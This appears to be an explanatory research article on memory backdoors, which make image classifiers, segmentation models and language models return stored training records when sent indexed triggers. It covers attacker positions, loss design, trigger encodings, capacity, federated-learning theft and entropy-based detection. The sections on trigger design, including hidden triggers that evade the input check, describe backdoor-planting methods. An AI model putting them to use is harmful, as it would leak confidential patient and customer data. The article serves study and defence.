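# Memory backdoors in neural networks: whether they can evade detection, and what would stop them

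## What is a memory backdoor, and who could plant one?

A memory backdoor is a hidden function in a neural network that makes the network return stored training records when it receives particular queries. Someone plants it during training, and to everyone else the finished model looks like an ordinary image classifier or chatbot. Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, named the attack and demonstrated it on image classifiers, on a model that marks out regions of brain scans, and on a language model. Their concern is confidentiality. Hospitals, banks and companies train models on data they are not allowed to publish, then let outsiders use the models on the assumption that the data stays private. If a model has a memory backdoor, an outsider who knows the right queries can extract training records from it.

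### Parameters, loss, logits and entropy

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. The image models that Luzon and colleagues attacked had roughly 4 to 28 million of them. Training sets their values. The data holder supplies n examples, each an input x with its correct answer y, and a loss function L measures how far the model's output f(x) lies from y. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters θ in small steps so as to lower the average loss:

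minimise over θ: (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training can settle on any parameters that achieve a low loss, whatever else they encode. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) pointed out in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* that an accurate model may use only a fraction of its capacity. Anyone who can add a term to the loss or examples to the training data can use the rest to teach the model a second task alongside the main task its owner wants. The owner typically accepts or rejects the model based on its accuracy on held-out test data, which measures only the main task.

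A classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits z into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Suppose a model gives a photograph logits of 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for horse. The probabilities are then about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. A model with a hundred classes outputs a hundred logits per query, which is enough to encode a small patch of an image.

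Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, and the unit is the bit. For the photograph above, and for a model that has no idea which animal it shows:

- H(0.946, 0.047, 0.006) ≈ 0.33 bits
- H(1/3, 1/3, 1/3) ≈ 1.58 bits

The same formula applies to images, using how often each brightness value occurs, and to text, using how often each character occurs. A random string of letters and digits usually scores higher than an English phrase of the same length.

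### From ordinary backdoors to memory backdoors

A model with an ordinary backdoor behaves normally until a trigger appears, then gives the answer the attacker wants. In the textbook case, the attacker adds a small visual pattern to a fraction of the training images and relabels them with a class the attacker chooses, so the model learns to associate the pattern with that class. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes the two situations researchers usually assume, in which a victim either downloads a poisoned dataset and trains on it or, lacking enough computing power, pays the attacker to do the training. Luzon and colleagues say the attacker must balance three quantities that should all be low: the error on normal inputs, the error on triggered inputs, and the chance that somebody notices the trigger.

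Their definition of a memory backdoor starts from a trigger function, G. It takes a number ι from an index and turns it into an input, the trigger for that number. Each number stands for exactly one record d_ι in the target set, the training records that the attacker wants to steal. The model has a memory backdoor if

f_θ(G(ι)) = d′_ι for every ι in the index,

where d′_ι is a reconstruction of the record d_ι. A record can be a whole text or just a piece of an image. The attacker counts through the index, sends each trigger, collects the answers and puts the pieces together. Luzon and colleagues liken the infected model to a data structure in which G makes the keys and the parameters hold the records in compressed form. Because G is a rule, an attacker who knows it can work out every trigger without having watched the training, which is important when nothing except the model ever leaves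 the building.

An ordinary backdoor needs only one trigger pattern to make a classifier mistake a stop sign for something else, whereas a memory backdoor needs a different trigger for every record, possibly tens of thousands of them. A memory backdoor also makes the classifier return parts of an image through outputs meant for class scores, while an ordinary backdoor only makes it return the wrong class. A defender can look for this unusual output, but it is much less noticeable in a segmentation model (one that labels every pixel), whose normal output is already the size of an image, or in a language model, which returns text either way.

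### How it differs from accidental memorisation

Models also memorise without anyone's help. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that reconstruct training data, use a definition by Vitaly Feldman that compares two training runs:

mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training with record i] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training without it]

A value near 1 means that the model gets the record right only because it was trained on it. The value measures how much the model's answer depends on the record, not how easily a stranger could extract the record. Researchers have nonetheless extracted training text from language models and training images from image generators by querying them.

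Luzon and colleagues describe three problems for such an attacker. There is no systematic way to find the memorised records, so the attacker sends a very large number of queries. The model has memorised only a few records, and they may not be the ones the attacker wants. The output may also be incomplete or invented, and an attacker who extracts a plausible credit card number from a language model cannot easily tell whether the model memorised it or made it up. Poisoning the training data can amplify the leak, but Luzon and colleagues report that the best-known attempt on language models recovered no more than about eight bits at a time.

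An index solves the problems of finding and choosing records, but only partly solves the problem of the model inventing them. In 2024 Luzon and colleagues conceded that there is "no *absolute* guarantee of authenticity". They relied on the observation that numbers inside the index returned images, while numbers outside it returned noise. In the abstract of the version presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2026, Luzon, Amit and colleagues went further and claimed guaranteed exact recovery. But the definition requires only a reconstruction, and in the 2024 experiments the reconstructions got worse as the target set grew, so "recognisable copies of real records" is a safer description than "exact data".

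### Where the idea came from

The central attacker, introduced by Song and colleagues in 2017, supplies the training code, never sees the data or the training run, and gets access to the trained model afterwards. That access can be white-box, where the attacker has the model's parameters, or black-box, where the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. For the white-box case, Song and colleagues hid training data in the parameters, and one text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents without losing accuracy. For the black-box case, they hid the data in the labels that the model gives to made-up inputs.

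A few years later, Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that changing a model's loss function could train it to do a second task when a trigger appears. Their model counted the faces in a picture, and when a certain set of pixels appeared, it also identified the person, which was still a classification task.

Amit, Levy and Mirsky (2023), in *Transpose Attack*, went further and stored whole images. They trained networks to do the main task when run forwards and to reproduce training images when run backwards, and they numbered the images so that an attacker could retrieve them in order. They distinguished this intentional memorisation from the accidental kind, where the attacker has no control over which records the model keeps. Running a network backwards requires its parameters, so an attacker who can only query the model can't use this method to extract the images.

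The same laboratory at Ben-Gurion University removed that restriction in November 2024 with the memory backdoor. The backdoor moves the numbering into the trigger, so the model can run in the normal direction and return records in reply to a query.

### Who could plant one

Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, sorts attackers on machine learning by whether they control the training set, the model, the source code, or only the queries. Anyone who could plant a memory backdoor controls one of the first three during training. Luzon and colleagues assume that this attacker cannot copy the data out directly, change the model's architecture, or harm its performance on its main task enough to make the owner suspicious.

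| Who | What they can change | What they have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who poisons data | Training records, before or after the organisation collects them | Queries, unless the owner publishes the model |
| Someone who writes or tampers with training code or a library | The loss, extra training examples, and which records the code picks out | Queries if the owner runs a service; weights if the owner publishes the model |
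| An insider, or a user of a training platform | The training code, from inside | Weights if they may export the model; otherwise queries |
| The server in federated learning | The training code that every participant runs | Weights, from each participant's update |

Poisoning data is probably the most awkward way to steal secrets. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, note that poisoning attacks generally assume an attacker who knows the targets in advance. Someone who can only contribute records to a dataset can attach triggers only to records they already have. Poisoning makes sense for someone who can edit the collected dataset but cannot take it away. It also suits some models better than others, since an ordinary class label cannot hold a patch of an image. Luzon and colleagues used tampered training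 code in their image experiments, but they state that poisoned data would also work for segmentation and language models.

Training code differs because it runs where the data is, so it can select records that its author has never seen. Song and colleagues assumed a strongly isolated platform where the code could not contact anybody while it ran. Their attack still worked, because only the model had to leave the platform. An attacker could also tamper with code that someone else wrote. Amit and colleagues point to a compromised dependency of PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, as a real case of the kind of break-in that would be enough. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) also studies a malicious supplier of training code, whose customers hold sensitive data such as clinical records. Li and colleagues found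 that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the main public repository of models, require the user to run code supplied with the model.

The insider may have legitimate access. Some platforms let researchers train models on confidential medical images and export the trained model but not the images. Amit and colleagues expect such a platform to check that the model does its stated job before the user can take the weights, perhaps requiring as little as 60% accuracy.

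In federated learning, several data holders, such as a group of banks building a fraud detector, train locally and send a central server their model updates instead of their data. The server normally distributes the training code as well. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, the slides for an NDSS talk by Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2026), focuses on the threat from a compromised server. Such a server can distribute code that makes each participant's model memorise training data, then recover that data from the participant's update. It also decides which updates go into the shared model, so the shared model's accuracy is only weak evidence that no attack took place.

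The move from a deployed model in 2024 to a federated server in 2026 changes what a defender can observe. An attacker who can only query the model has to send the triggers through the owner's interface, where the owner can inspect both the triggers and the answers. If the attacker holds the weights, they run the queries on a private machine, where the owner's filters don't apply. Any protection then has to come earlier, from checking the training code or the model before it is handed over.

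Research on language models has since added another possible attacker, the supplier of the base model. Many companies fine-tune an openly published model, meaning they continue its training on their own data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* that a supplier who prepares the model before release can later recover much of that private data just by querying the fine-tuned model. In their realistic setting, they recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries in the fine-tuning data word for word. This attack is closely related to a memory backdoor but is not one, because the supplier has no index that assigns a number to each record. It does show that an attacker needs no access to the victim's training data or training code.

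### A use for the data's owner

Luzon and colleagues also suggest a legitimate use. People who suspect that companies train models on their work without permission could plant a memory backdoor in their own data, then query the suspect model and show that it outputs their records.

The idea fits the standard of proof in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024), which requires an owner to show that the result would be unlikely if the model had never trained on the data. Membership inference, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in the training set, usually fails that standard because outsiders can't rebuild a large model with the disputed data left out and see how it behaves. The paper accepts three alternatives: extracting the data, watermarking it, and testing for canaries, which are distinctive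 strings that the owner planted beforehand. If the owner draws one canary at random from 1,000 equally plausible strings, a model that never trained on it will rank it first about once in 1,000 tries. A model that outputs a long record in reply to that record's own trigger would be stronger evidence still. However, the owner can plant a backdoor only through the training data, and depends on the other party leaving the planted examples intact.

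### The question left open

Luzon and colleagues called their triggers "relatively easy to detect" and proposed lightweight countermeasures. For image classifiers, they suggested checking the entropy of the input images or the output logits. For language models, they suggested a prompt filter that removes random-looking strings. They expected memory backdoors to develop as ordinary backdoors had, with conspicuous early triggers followed by ones that were very hard to see. They warned that more covert versions "could bypass this approach", but left it to others to find out whether they would.

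## How does a model store records and return them on request?

Luzon and colleagues proposed checking a model's inputs and outputs, both of which are unusual during an attack because of how the model stores its records. A backdoored classifier stores images in its parameters rather than as separate files. The attacker's training code adjusts the parameters until certain artificial inputs make the model output numbers that match the pixels of a training image.

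### Two tasks in one loss function

To do this, the code adds a second term to the loss. For an image classifier the total becomes

L_total = L_CE(f_θ(x), y) + λ · L_mem(f_θ(t), p)

The first term is the ordinary loss for the main task, cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy is about 4.6 for a model that guesses evenly among 100 classes, and about 0.06 for one that gives the correct class a probability of 94.6%. In the second term, t is a trigger and p is the piece of a training image that belongs to it. L_mem measures how far the model's output is from p by adding the mean absolute error and the mean squared error over the pixels. The number λ sets the weight of the second task.

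Suppose three pixels have a brightness of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, and the model outputs 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The mean absolute error is 0.1 and the mean squared error is about 0.017, so L_mem, their sum, is about 0.117. That would have little effect on training next to a cross-entropy of 4.6. Luzon and colleagues set λ to 100, so the same error adds 11.7 to the loss.

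At each training step, the code takes 128 ordinary images and 128 triggers, computes both terms and updates the parameters once. Luzon and colleagues trained for 250 to 500 passes, depending on the dataset, but a rule could end training early based on the reconstruction loss, which measures performance on the attacker's task.

The model uses the same outputs for class scores and for pixels, but no single input has to produce both. A photograph should produce class scores, while a trigger, which looks nothing like a photograph, should produce pixels. Luzon and colleagues concluded that the two tasks can coexist as long as the model has enough parameters, though they could not tell how the tasks share those parameters.

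### One photograph in 27 queries

CIFAR-100 is a standard collection of colour photographs in 100 classes, with 50,000 images for training. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels (red, green and blue), which makes 3,072 numbers. A classifier for these images outputs only 100 numbers per query, so it cannot return a whole photograph at once. It can return a square patch of at most 10 × 10 pixels from one colour channel.

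Three rows of three such patches cover 30 × 30 pixels, slightly less than the whole photograph. With nine patches in each of three channels, the attacker needs 9 × 3 = 27 queries per image. Patches also didn't quite cover the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so Luzon and colleagues shrank each of those images by one pixel before storing it.

The number of queries depends on the number of classes and on the size of the images:

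| Dataset | Classes | Patch size | Patches per channel | Channels | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 3 × 3 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 100 | 10 × 10 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| VGGFace2 (faces, 120 × 120 pixels) | 400 | 20 × 20 | 36 | 3 | 108 |

Each index entry uses four numbers to identify a patch uniquely: the class k, the position i of the image within that class, the patch l and the colour channel c. For example, (33, 110, 4, 0) refers to the red channel of patch 4 in image 110 of class 33. To retrieve a whole image, the attacker fixes k and i and goes through all 27 combinations of l and c. A target set of 5,000 photographs therefore needs 135,000 entries.

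The attacker can write this index without seeing any of the data. The number of classes is usually public, and the training code can number the images as it reads them. The attacker doesn't need to know how many images each class contains, because they can request images in order until the model returns noise. For one of their two trigger designs, Luzon and colleagues combined three of the numbers into one, l + 9c + 27i for CIFAR-100, so that each image takes up 27 consecutive places in its class. They did this because they had noticed that the model stored images better when neighbouring patches had neighbouring numbers.

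The trigger function then draws the four numbers as a picture. In the main design, the positions of small squares encode the class and the image number, a bright block marks the location of the patch, and a strip along the bottom marks the colour channel. The rest of the picture is black, so an entropy check on the input could detect it. The second design hides the numbers inside a real photograph but stores images less well.

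Larger patches produce better copies and require fewer queries. When VGG-16, a convolutional network, stored 200 photographs, patches of 10 × 10 pixels gave a similarity score of 0.735 with 27 queries per image. Patches of 5 × 5 gave 0.665 with 108 queries, and patches of 3 × 3 gave 0.575 with 300. Smaller patches probably give worse copies because the model has to distinguish many more triggers.

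The design assumes that the service returns all of its logits. Some services return only probabilities, but Luzon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker can estimate the logits from those probabilities quite accurately.

### What the image models stored, and what it cost

The similarity score is SSIM, short for structural similarity. It compares small windows of two images a and b and averages the results:

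SSIM(a, b) = [(2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂)] / [(μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂)]

Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² its variance, σₐ_b the covariance between the two windows, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Blurring lowers the score because it reduces the variance and weakens the match between the windows.

The following results from the 2024 version are for CIFAR-100 and the main trigger design. The last column is the uncompressed size of the stored photographs divided by the model's number of parameters.

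| Model | Parameters | Images stored | SSIM | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Uncompressed bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic convolutional network | 27.6M | 100 | 0.827 | 0.611 | 0.615 | 0.09 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2M | 200 | 0.719 | 0.652 | 0.633 | 0.3 |
| Vision transformer | 21.3M | 2,000 | 0.977 | 0.714 | 0.619 | 2.3 |
| Vision transformer | 21.3M | 5,000 | 0.915 | 0.714 | 0.622 | 5.8 |
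| Vision transformer | 21.3M | 12,000 | about 0.74 | 0.714 | about 0.61 | 13.8 |
| Vision transformer | 21.3M | 15,000 | about 0.70 | 0.714 | about 0.60 | 17.3 |

A vision transformer, which divides an image into tiles and relates every tile to every other, stored far more than a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters. When the transformer stored 5,000 photographs, a tenth of the training set, its reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.915, and its accuracy fell from 0.714 to 0.622.

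Almost all of the harm to the transformer's main task had already happened at 2,000 stored images, although Luzon and colleagues say that storing more images increases the harm. Between 2,000 and 15,000 images, the transformer's accuracy changed by only about two percentage points, while SSIM fell from 0.977 to about 0.70. Most of the loss of accuracy seems to come from learning the second task at all, and additional images mainly reduce the quality of the copies. An attacker who accepts that loss therefore has little reason to steal only a few images.

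An owner who had trained the same transformer on the same data with clean code would easily notice the nine-point drop. Without that comparison, a score of 0.622 looks normal, since the clean convolutional networks in the same experiments scored 0.611 and 0.652.

The results on faces were similar. The main task was to recognise 400 people from photographs in the VGGFace2 dataset. A vision transformer that stored 5,000 faces lost 8.77% in accuracy from a baseline of 0.70.

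The most worrying result for hospitals comes from a segmentation model for brain MRI scans, which can return a whole image without dividing it into patches. Luzon and colleagues measured its main task with the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), where A is the region the model marks and B is the correct region. If both regions contain 100 pixels and share 88 of them, the score is 0.88. The clean model scored 0.877. The backdoored model stored the entire training set of about 3,000 images, and its score fell by 4.2%. In the abstract of the 2026 version, Luzon and colleagues report a 3% drop in performance for extracting a medical segmentation dataset.

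Luzon and colleagues think that image-to-image models are especially vulnerable because they are already good at reconstructing data. The backdoor also reduces the model's performance so little that an owner could easily mistake the drop for ordinary variation between training runs.

### How much can a model hold?

A straight line, y = a + bx, has two parameters and can pass exactly through any two points with different values of x. The parameters a and b then store both points, because putting in either point's x returns its y. A line fitted to three points will usually miss all of them slightly. Similarly, as the target set grows, a neural network's copies of the images gradually get worse, but there is no fixed number of images at which storage stops.

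One CIFAR-100 photograph has 32 × 32 × 3 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits, so 5,000 photographs take up about 123 million bits. Divided among 21.3 million parameters, that is 5.8 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. If the same figure held for the vision transformer, it could store about 77 million bits, or 62% of the uncompressed photographs, with no capacity left for classification. The estimate is only a rough guide because it comes from a different kind of model, but it fits the results reasonably well: the copies were almost perfect at 2.3 bits per parameter, visibly worse at 5.8, and much worse at 13.8.

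The larger images can't fit uncompressed in the weights of the models that stored them, however an attacker sets those weights. This conclusion is firmer because it doesn't depend on that estimate. Computers commonly store a parameter in 32 bits, so the weights of the face recognition model take up about 680 million bits, while the 5,000 faces it stored would take up about 1.7 billion bits uncompressed. The weights of the segmentation model take up about 690 million bits, and its brain scans would take up about 1.2 billion bits uncompressed.

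Compression doesn't have to lose detail. Ordinary file formats can shrink photographs and restore every pixel, because photographs are repetitive. Aligned faces also have much in common, as do brain scans with their large dark borders. The arithmetic alone therefore proves only that the models compress the images. The evidence that they also lose detail is that the SSIM was below 1 in every CIFAR-100 experiment.

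On MNIST, Luzon and colleagues measured both SSIM and feature accuracy, which tests whether a separate, highly accurate classifier still recognises the reconstructed image. As the model stored more digits, SSIM fell but feature accuracy rose. The model had run out of capacity and was returning the average digit of each class, so an attacker who requested one person's handwritten 7 got a typical 7 instead. Feature accuracy rose because typical digits are easy to classify, even though they are not the stored records.

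This further weakens the claim that the attack guarantees authentic data, since a clean image doesn't prove the model has kept that particular record. The features that distinguish one patient's scan from the average scan are probably the hardest to compress, and an overfull model may lose them first. The privacy risk is still serious, because copies with an SSIM of 0.9 or more are close to the originals.

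A defender cannot work out how much a model could leak by counting its parameters. VGG-16 had nearly as many parameters as the transformer, but it stored 200 photographs less well than the transformer stored 12,000. VGG-16 was storing only 0.3 bits per parameter, so it is very unlikely to have run out of capacity. It had trouble reading the triggers. When Luzon and colleagues enlarged the squares in the trigger from one pixel to 3 × 3 pixels, VGG-16's SSIM rose from 0.368 to 0.725. The same change raised the transformer's SSIM only from 0.717 to 0.738 when it stored 12,000 photographs.

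The measured capacities also depend on how long the attacker trains. Larger models stored more, but capacity grew more slowly than model size. Luzon and colleagues attribute this to training every model for the same number of passes through the data. They expect longer training to increase capacity, so an attacker who trains for longer might exceed their figures.

### Storing text

A language model can return a whole record in one answer, so the index needs only one number per record. The trigger is a fixed phrase followed by an eight-character code computed from that number. Luzon and colleagues tested this on Flan-T5-large, a language model with 783 million parameters, and simulated a company that fine-tunes it with a tampered training library. The library added triggers and their records to each batch, at a rate of 30%, over five passes through the data. Removing duplicates from the data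 beforehand, as companies often do to reduce memorisation, doesn't prevent this because the library adds the repetitions during training.

The researchers used two datasets, one of programming problems and one of general instructions with responses. For the programming data, they used GPT-4o, another language model, to judge whether the returned code matched the original. For the instruction data, they converted the original and returned texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between the two. They counted a similarity above 0.9 as nearly perfect and above 0.5 as good.

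| Records stored | Code judged to match | Main-task success on code | Instruction records above 0.9 | Instruction records above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | – | 31.0% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.0% | 29.5% | 20.3% | 28.5% |
| 2,000 | 96.3% | 29.4% | 20.3% | 29.7% |
| 3,000 | 95.4% | 28.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% |
| 5,000 | 96.5% | 27.9% | 27.1% | 37.4% |
| 10,000 | 96.0% | 28.0% | – | – |

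In Luzon and colleagues' table, about 1,870 of 5,000 instruction records came back in good form, including about 1,350 that were nearly perfect. More than 3,000 did not come back in good form. These results are weaker than the paper's claims that the attack succeeded on both datasets and extracted 5,000 instruction records.

The result for code is much stronger, although a match did not have to be a word-for-word copy. GPT-4o judged, yes or no, whether the two pieces of code were similar enough. Even with this lenient test, 96% is good evidence of storage, because the trigger contains only a fixed phrase and a meaningless identifier. A model could not work out from these which of 10,000 programs to return unless it had learned the connection in training. This is true even for the many simple records, such as a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, which most programming models could write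 if asked.

The different tests may explain part of the gap between the two datasets, but a lack of capacity almost certainly does not. If each record had 1,000 characters of 8 bits, 10,000 records would take up 80 million bits, or about 0.1 bits per parameter. The share of instruction records that the model returned nearly perfectly also rose from 20.3% to 27.1% as the target set grew, whereas it would fall if the model were running out of capacity. But Luzon and colleagues report in the slides for their 2026 talk that success falls as the attacker steals more, so this pattern may not be stable.

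The backdoor only slightly reduced performance on the main task. Success on programming problems fell from 31% to about 28%, and the model gave good answers to ordinary instructions at least as often as the clean model did. An owner checking accuracy would see even less evidence of the backdoor than with the image classifiers.

### Stealing from participants in federated learning

Accuracy becomes a still weaker signal in the federated version that Luzon and colleagues presented in 2026. In a normal round, the server sends out the current shared model and averages the locally trained versions that come back:

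θ_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) θₖ

where θₖ are the parameters from participant k, nₖ is the number of that participant's training records and n is the total.

A malicious server changes this in three places. It first supplies training code that contains the reconstruction loss, so the targeted participant's model stores part of the local data. When that participant returns its update, the server combines the update with the model it sent out to get a complete backdoored model, which it can query in private. Finally, the server leaves the targeted participant's update out of the average.

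In the 2024 experiments, the backdoor took nine points of accuracy from the model the owner was going to use. In the federated version, the last step hides this loss, because the damaged model never becomes part of the shared one. According to the slides, the server targets one participant per round in rotation, and the shared model's accuracy did not change. That is plausible when many participants hold similar data, because the average loses little if one is missing for a round. In a group of three hospitals with very different patients, leaving one out could reduce accuracy more.

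The targeted participant has a better chance of noticing the backdoor, because it has the backdoored model on its own computers before it sends the update. It could test the model's accuracy or read the training code. In the 2026 abstract, Luzon and colleagues say the attack needs only a small code change, which can easily escape a participant's checks. They also say the attack has high capacity and robustness, but the abstract gives no figures for either.

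Rotation also lets the server collect more good copies than a single model can hold. The server gets a fresh model each time it targets the same participant and can request the next part of the dataset. According to the abstract, it can steal a participant's entire dataset over several rounds. At the rates from the 2024 experiments, the server would need 10 targeted rounds to steal all of a participant's 50,000 CIFAR-100 photographs at an SSIM of about 0.92, or 25 rounds at about 0.98. The models in those experiments trained for up to 500 passes through the data, but participants in federated learning often make only a few passes per round, so a real server might need many more rounds or have to request suspiciously long training.

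## How well do entropy checks and prompt filters catch the published attacks?

In 2024, Luzon and colleagues suggested entropy checks and a prompt filter, which inspect what customers send and what the model returns. An owner can use these even when the model's accuracy doesn't reveal a memory backdoor. They don't help against a malicious federated server, which never sends its queries through the owner's interface. In the slides for their 2026 talk, Luzon and colleagues show no such check and call for inspecting the training code instead.

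### Measuring the image

To check an image, the owner computes the entropy of its brightness values. The main trigger design is an easy target because most of the picture is black. The trigger for the red channel of patch 4 in image 110 of class 33, for example, lights up roughly 180 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-100 image and leaves the rest at zero. If the lit values are all equal, the entropy is

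H(0.059, 0.941) ≈ 0.32 bits

A photograph that used all 256 brightness values equally often would have 8 bits of entropy. Ordinary photographs usually have several bits, so Luzon and colleagues flag images with very low entropy.

The entropy check fails against the other design, which hides the numbers inside a real photograph, because the altered photograph has nearly the same mix of brightness values as the original.

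The check might also struggle where legitimate images are mostly dark. Luzon and colleagues tested it only on CIFAR-100, which consists of everyday photographs. MNIST digits and brain scans contain large dark areas, so their entropy is lower than a typical photograph's and closer to that of the triggers. A hospital would have to measure the entropy of its own scans before choosing a limit.

### Measuring the output

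For the output check, the owner runs a set of trusted images through the model, turns each set of logits into probabilities and computes the entropy. This gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how far the values typically lie from the mean. The owner then flags a new input x if

|H(f_θ(x)) − μ| > 2.5σ

If honest images have a mean entropy of 1 bit and a standard deviation of 1 bit, the limits are −1.5 and 3.5 bits. Entropy is never negative, so only the upper limit has any effect.

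The entropy of an image patch is far above that limit. Its pixels have brightness values between 0 and 1, and the backdoored model returns those values as logits. Converting logits to probabilities makes a class e ≈ 2.72 times as likely as one whose logit is lower by 1. The brightest pixel in a patch therefore gets at most 2.72 times the probability of the darkest, and all 100 classes appear about equally likely. The highest possible entropy for 100 classes is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, and the entropy of a patch cannot fall below about 6.47 bits. A model that recognises a photograph usually gives one class a much higher logit than the rest, so the entropy is low.

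The owner can run an entropy check without a clean copy of the model, because a backdoored model still gives ordinary answers to ordinary photographs. But the check depends on the backdoor writing pixel values directly into the logits, so it can't detect stored data that the model releases in normal-looking answers.

Luzon and colleagues report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the share of honest images wrongly flagged. AUC equals the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen trigger as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest image. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% is perfect.

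| Model | Overt trigger, input check | Overt trigger, output check | Hidden trigger, input check | Hidden trigger, output check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic convolutional network | 100 | 100 | 57.75 | 100 |
| VGG-16 | 100 | 99.67 | 55 | 97.94 |
| Vision transformer | 100 | 99.4 | 58.82 | 97.49 |

The input check detects the hidden trigger little better than chance, so on its own it protects an owner only against attackers who don't try to hide. The output check is the better choice because it works well on both designs.

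However, some of the output-check figures for the hidden trigger come from backdoors that barely worked. When VGG-16 stored 200 photographs with that trigger, its copies had an SSIM of 0.202, so detecting its triggers protects very little. The transformer's result, which is the lowest for the output check, is more informative because the model's copies were better, with an SSIM of 0.685 for 2,000 photographs.

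All three models were classifiers for CIFAR-100. Luzon and colleagues report no detection results for the face recognition model or for the segmentation model that stored a whole set of brain scans. They recommend the output check for models whose normal output is not an image, which excludes segmentation models.

### False alarms

AUC summarises a detector's performance over every possible limit, but an owner has to choose one. Two very different situations could produce the transformer's score of about 97.5:

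- All triggers have the same entropy, and 2.5% of honest photographs have a higher one. To catch any triggers at all, the owner must also flag those honest photographs, which is 25,000 in every million.
- 95% of triggers score above every honest photograph, and the other 5% look exactly like honest ones. The owner can catch 95% without a single false alarm but will miss most or all of the rest.

The second case gives 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, because the detector can only guess on the last 5% of triggers. If an attacker sent 135,000 triggers to steal 5,000 photographs, about 6,750 would get through. That is enough patches for 250 photographs, but if the misses were random, the attacker would get only one or two of the 27 patches in each photograph. Luzon and colleagues don't report enough to tell these cases apart. They also don't report how many triggers the 2.5σ rule catches, or how many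 benign images it flags.

The number of false alarms depends on how the entropies of honest images are distributed. If they followed a normal distribution, about 1.2% of them would lie more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, causing about 12,000 false alarms per million honest queries.

The entropies probably follow a roughly exponential distribution rather than a normal one. A well-trained classifier assigns high probability to a single class for most photographs, so many entropies are close to zero, with a long tail of higher values for ambiguous images. For any distribution with a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality implies that at most 1/2.5², or 16%, of the values lie 2.5 or more standard deviations from the mean.

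| Distribution of honest entropies | Share flagged | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, both limits | 1.24% | 12,400 |
| Normal, upper limit only | 0.62% | 6,200 |
| Exponential | 3.0% | 30,200 |
| Worst case for any distribution | 16% | 160,000 |

An owner can avoid this guesswork by setting the limit directly from honest data, for example at the value that only one honest image in 1,000 exceeds. The owner still has to decide how many missed attacks to accept.

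The false alarms also affect some customers more than others. The output check flags photographs that are hard for the model to classify, such as blurred pictures or pictures of objects outside its classes. In a medical classifier, those could be the ambiguous scans for which a doctor most wants the full list of scores. Withholding every high-entropy answer would therefore do more harm than one would expect from the percentages.

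Most alarms would be false if the attacker extracted data slowly. Suppose a service receives a million legitimate queries a day, and an attacker uses 27 queries a day to extract one CIFAR-100 photograph. Even if the check caught all 27, the owner would get about 460 false alarms for every real one.

Counting alarms per customer makes the attack on classifiers much easier to detect, because the attacker has to send many queries for each image. At a false-alarm rate of 1.24%, a customer who sends 27 honest photographs sets off 0.3 alarms on average, while an attacker who sends 27 triggers sets off nearly 27. This works only if the owner can link the queries to one customer.

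The owner must also choose carefully which data to use for calculating the limits. Luzon and colleagues suggest the training set or trusted production data, although they used held-out images in their own test. Training images may give limits that are too tight, since models tend to be more confident about images they have trained on. Production data is riskier because it may already contain triggers. Suppose the owner uses a million recent queries, and 135,000 of them are triggers whose outputs have an entropy of 6.5 bits. If the entropy for honest queries has a mean of 1 bit and a standard deviation of 1 bit, the triggers raise the overall mean to 1.74 and the standard deviation to 2.10, which puts the upper limit at about 7.0 bits. The entropy of an output over 100 classes cannot exceed 6.64 bits, so the check would never flag anything.

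### Why STRIP measures something else

*STRIP* (2019) describes an older defence that also uses entropy but is suited to ordinary backdoors. The owner blends an incoming image with each of N images from a held-out set, runs the blends through the model and measures how random the predicted classes are. Blending a clean photograph of a cat with a bus or a tree changes the prediction. If the incoming image contains an ordinary trigger, the trigger remains visible in the blends and keeps forcing the same class.

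Suppose the owner makes ten blends. If the model labels all ten as a speed limit sign, the entropy of the predictions is 0 bits. If the predictions are spread evenly over five classes, the entropy is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. STRIP treats low entropy as the sign of an attack, whereas Luzon and colleagues' output check catches triggers because their entropy is high.

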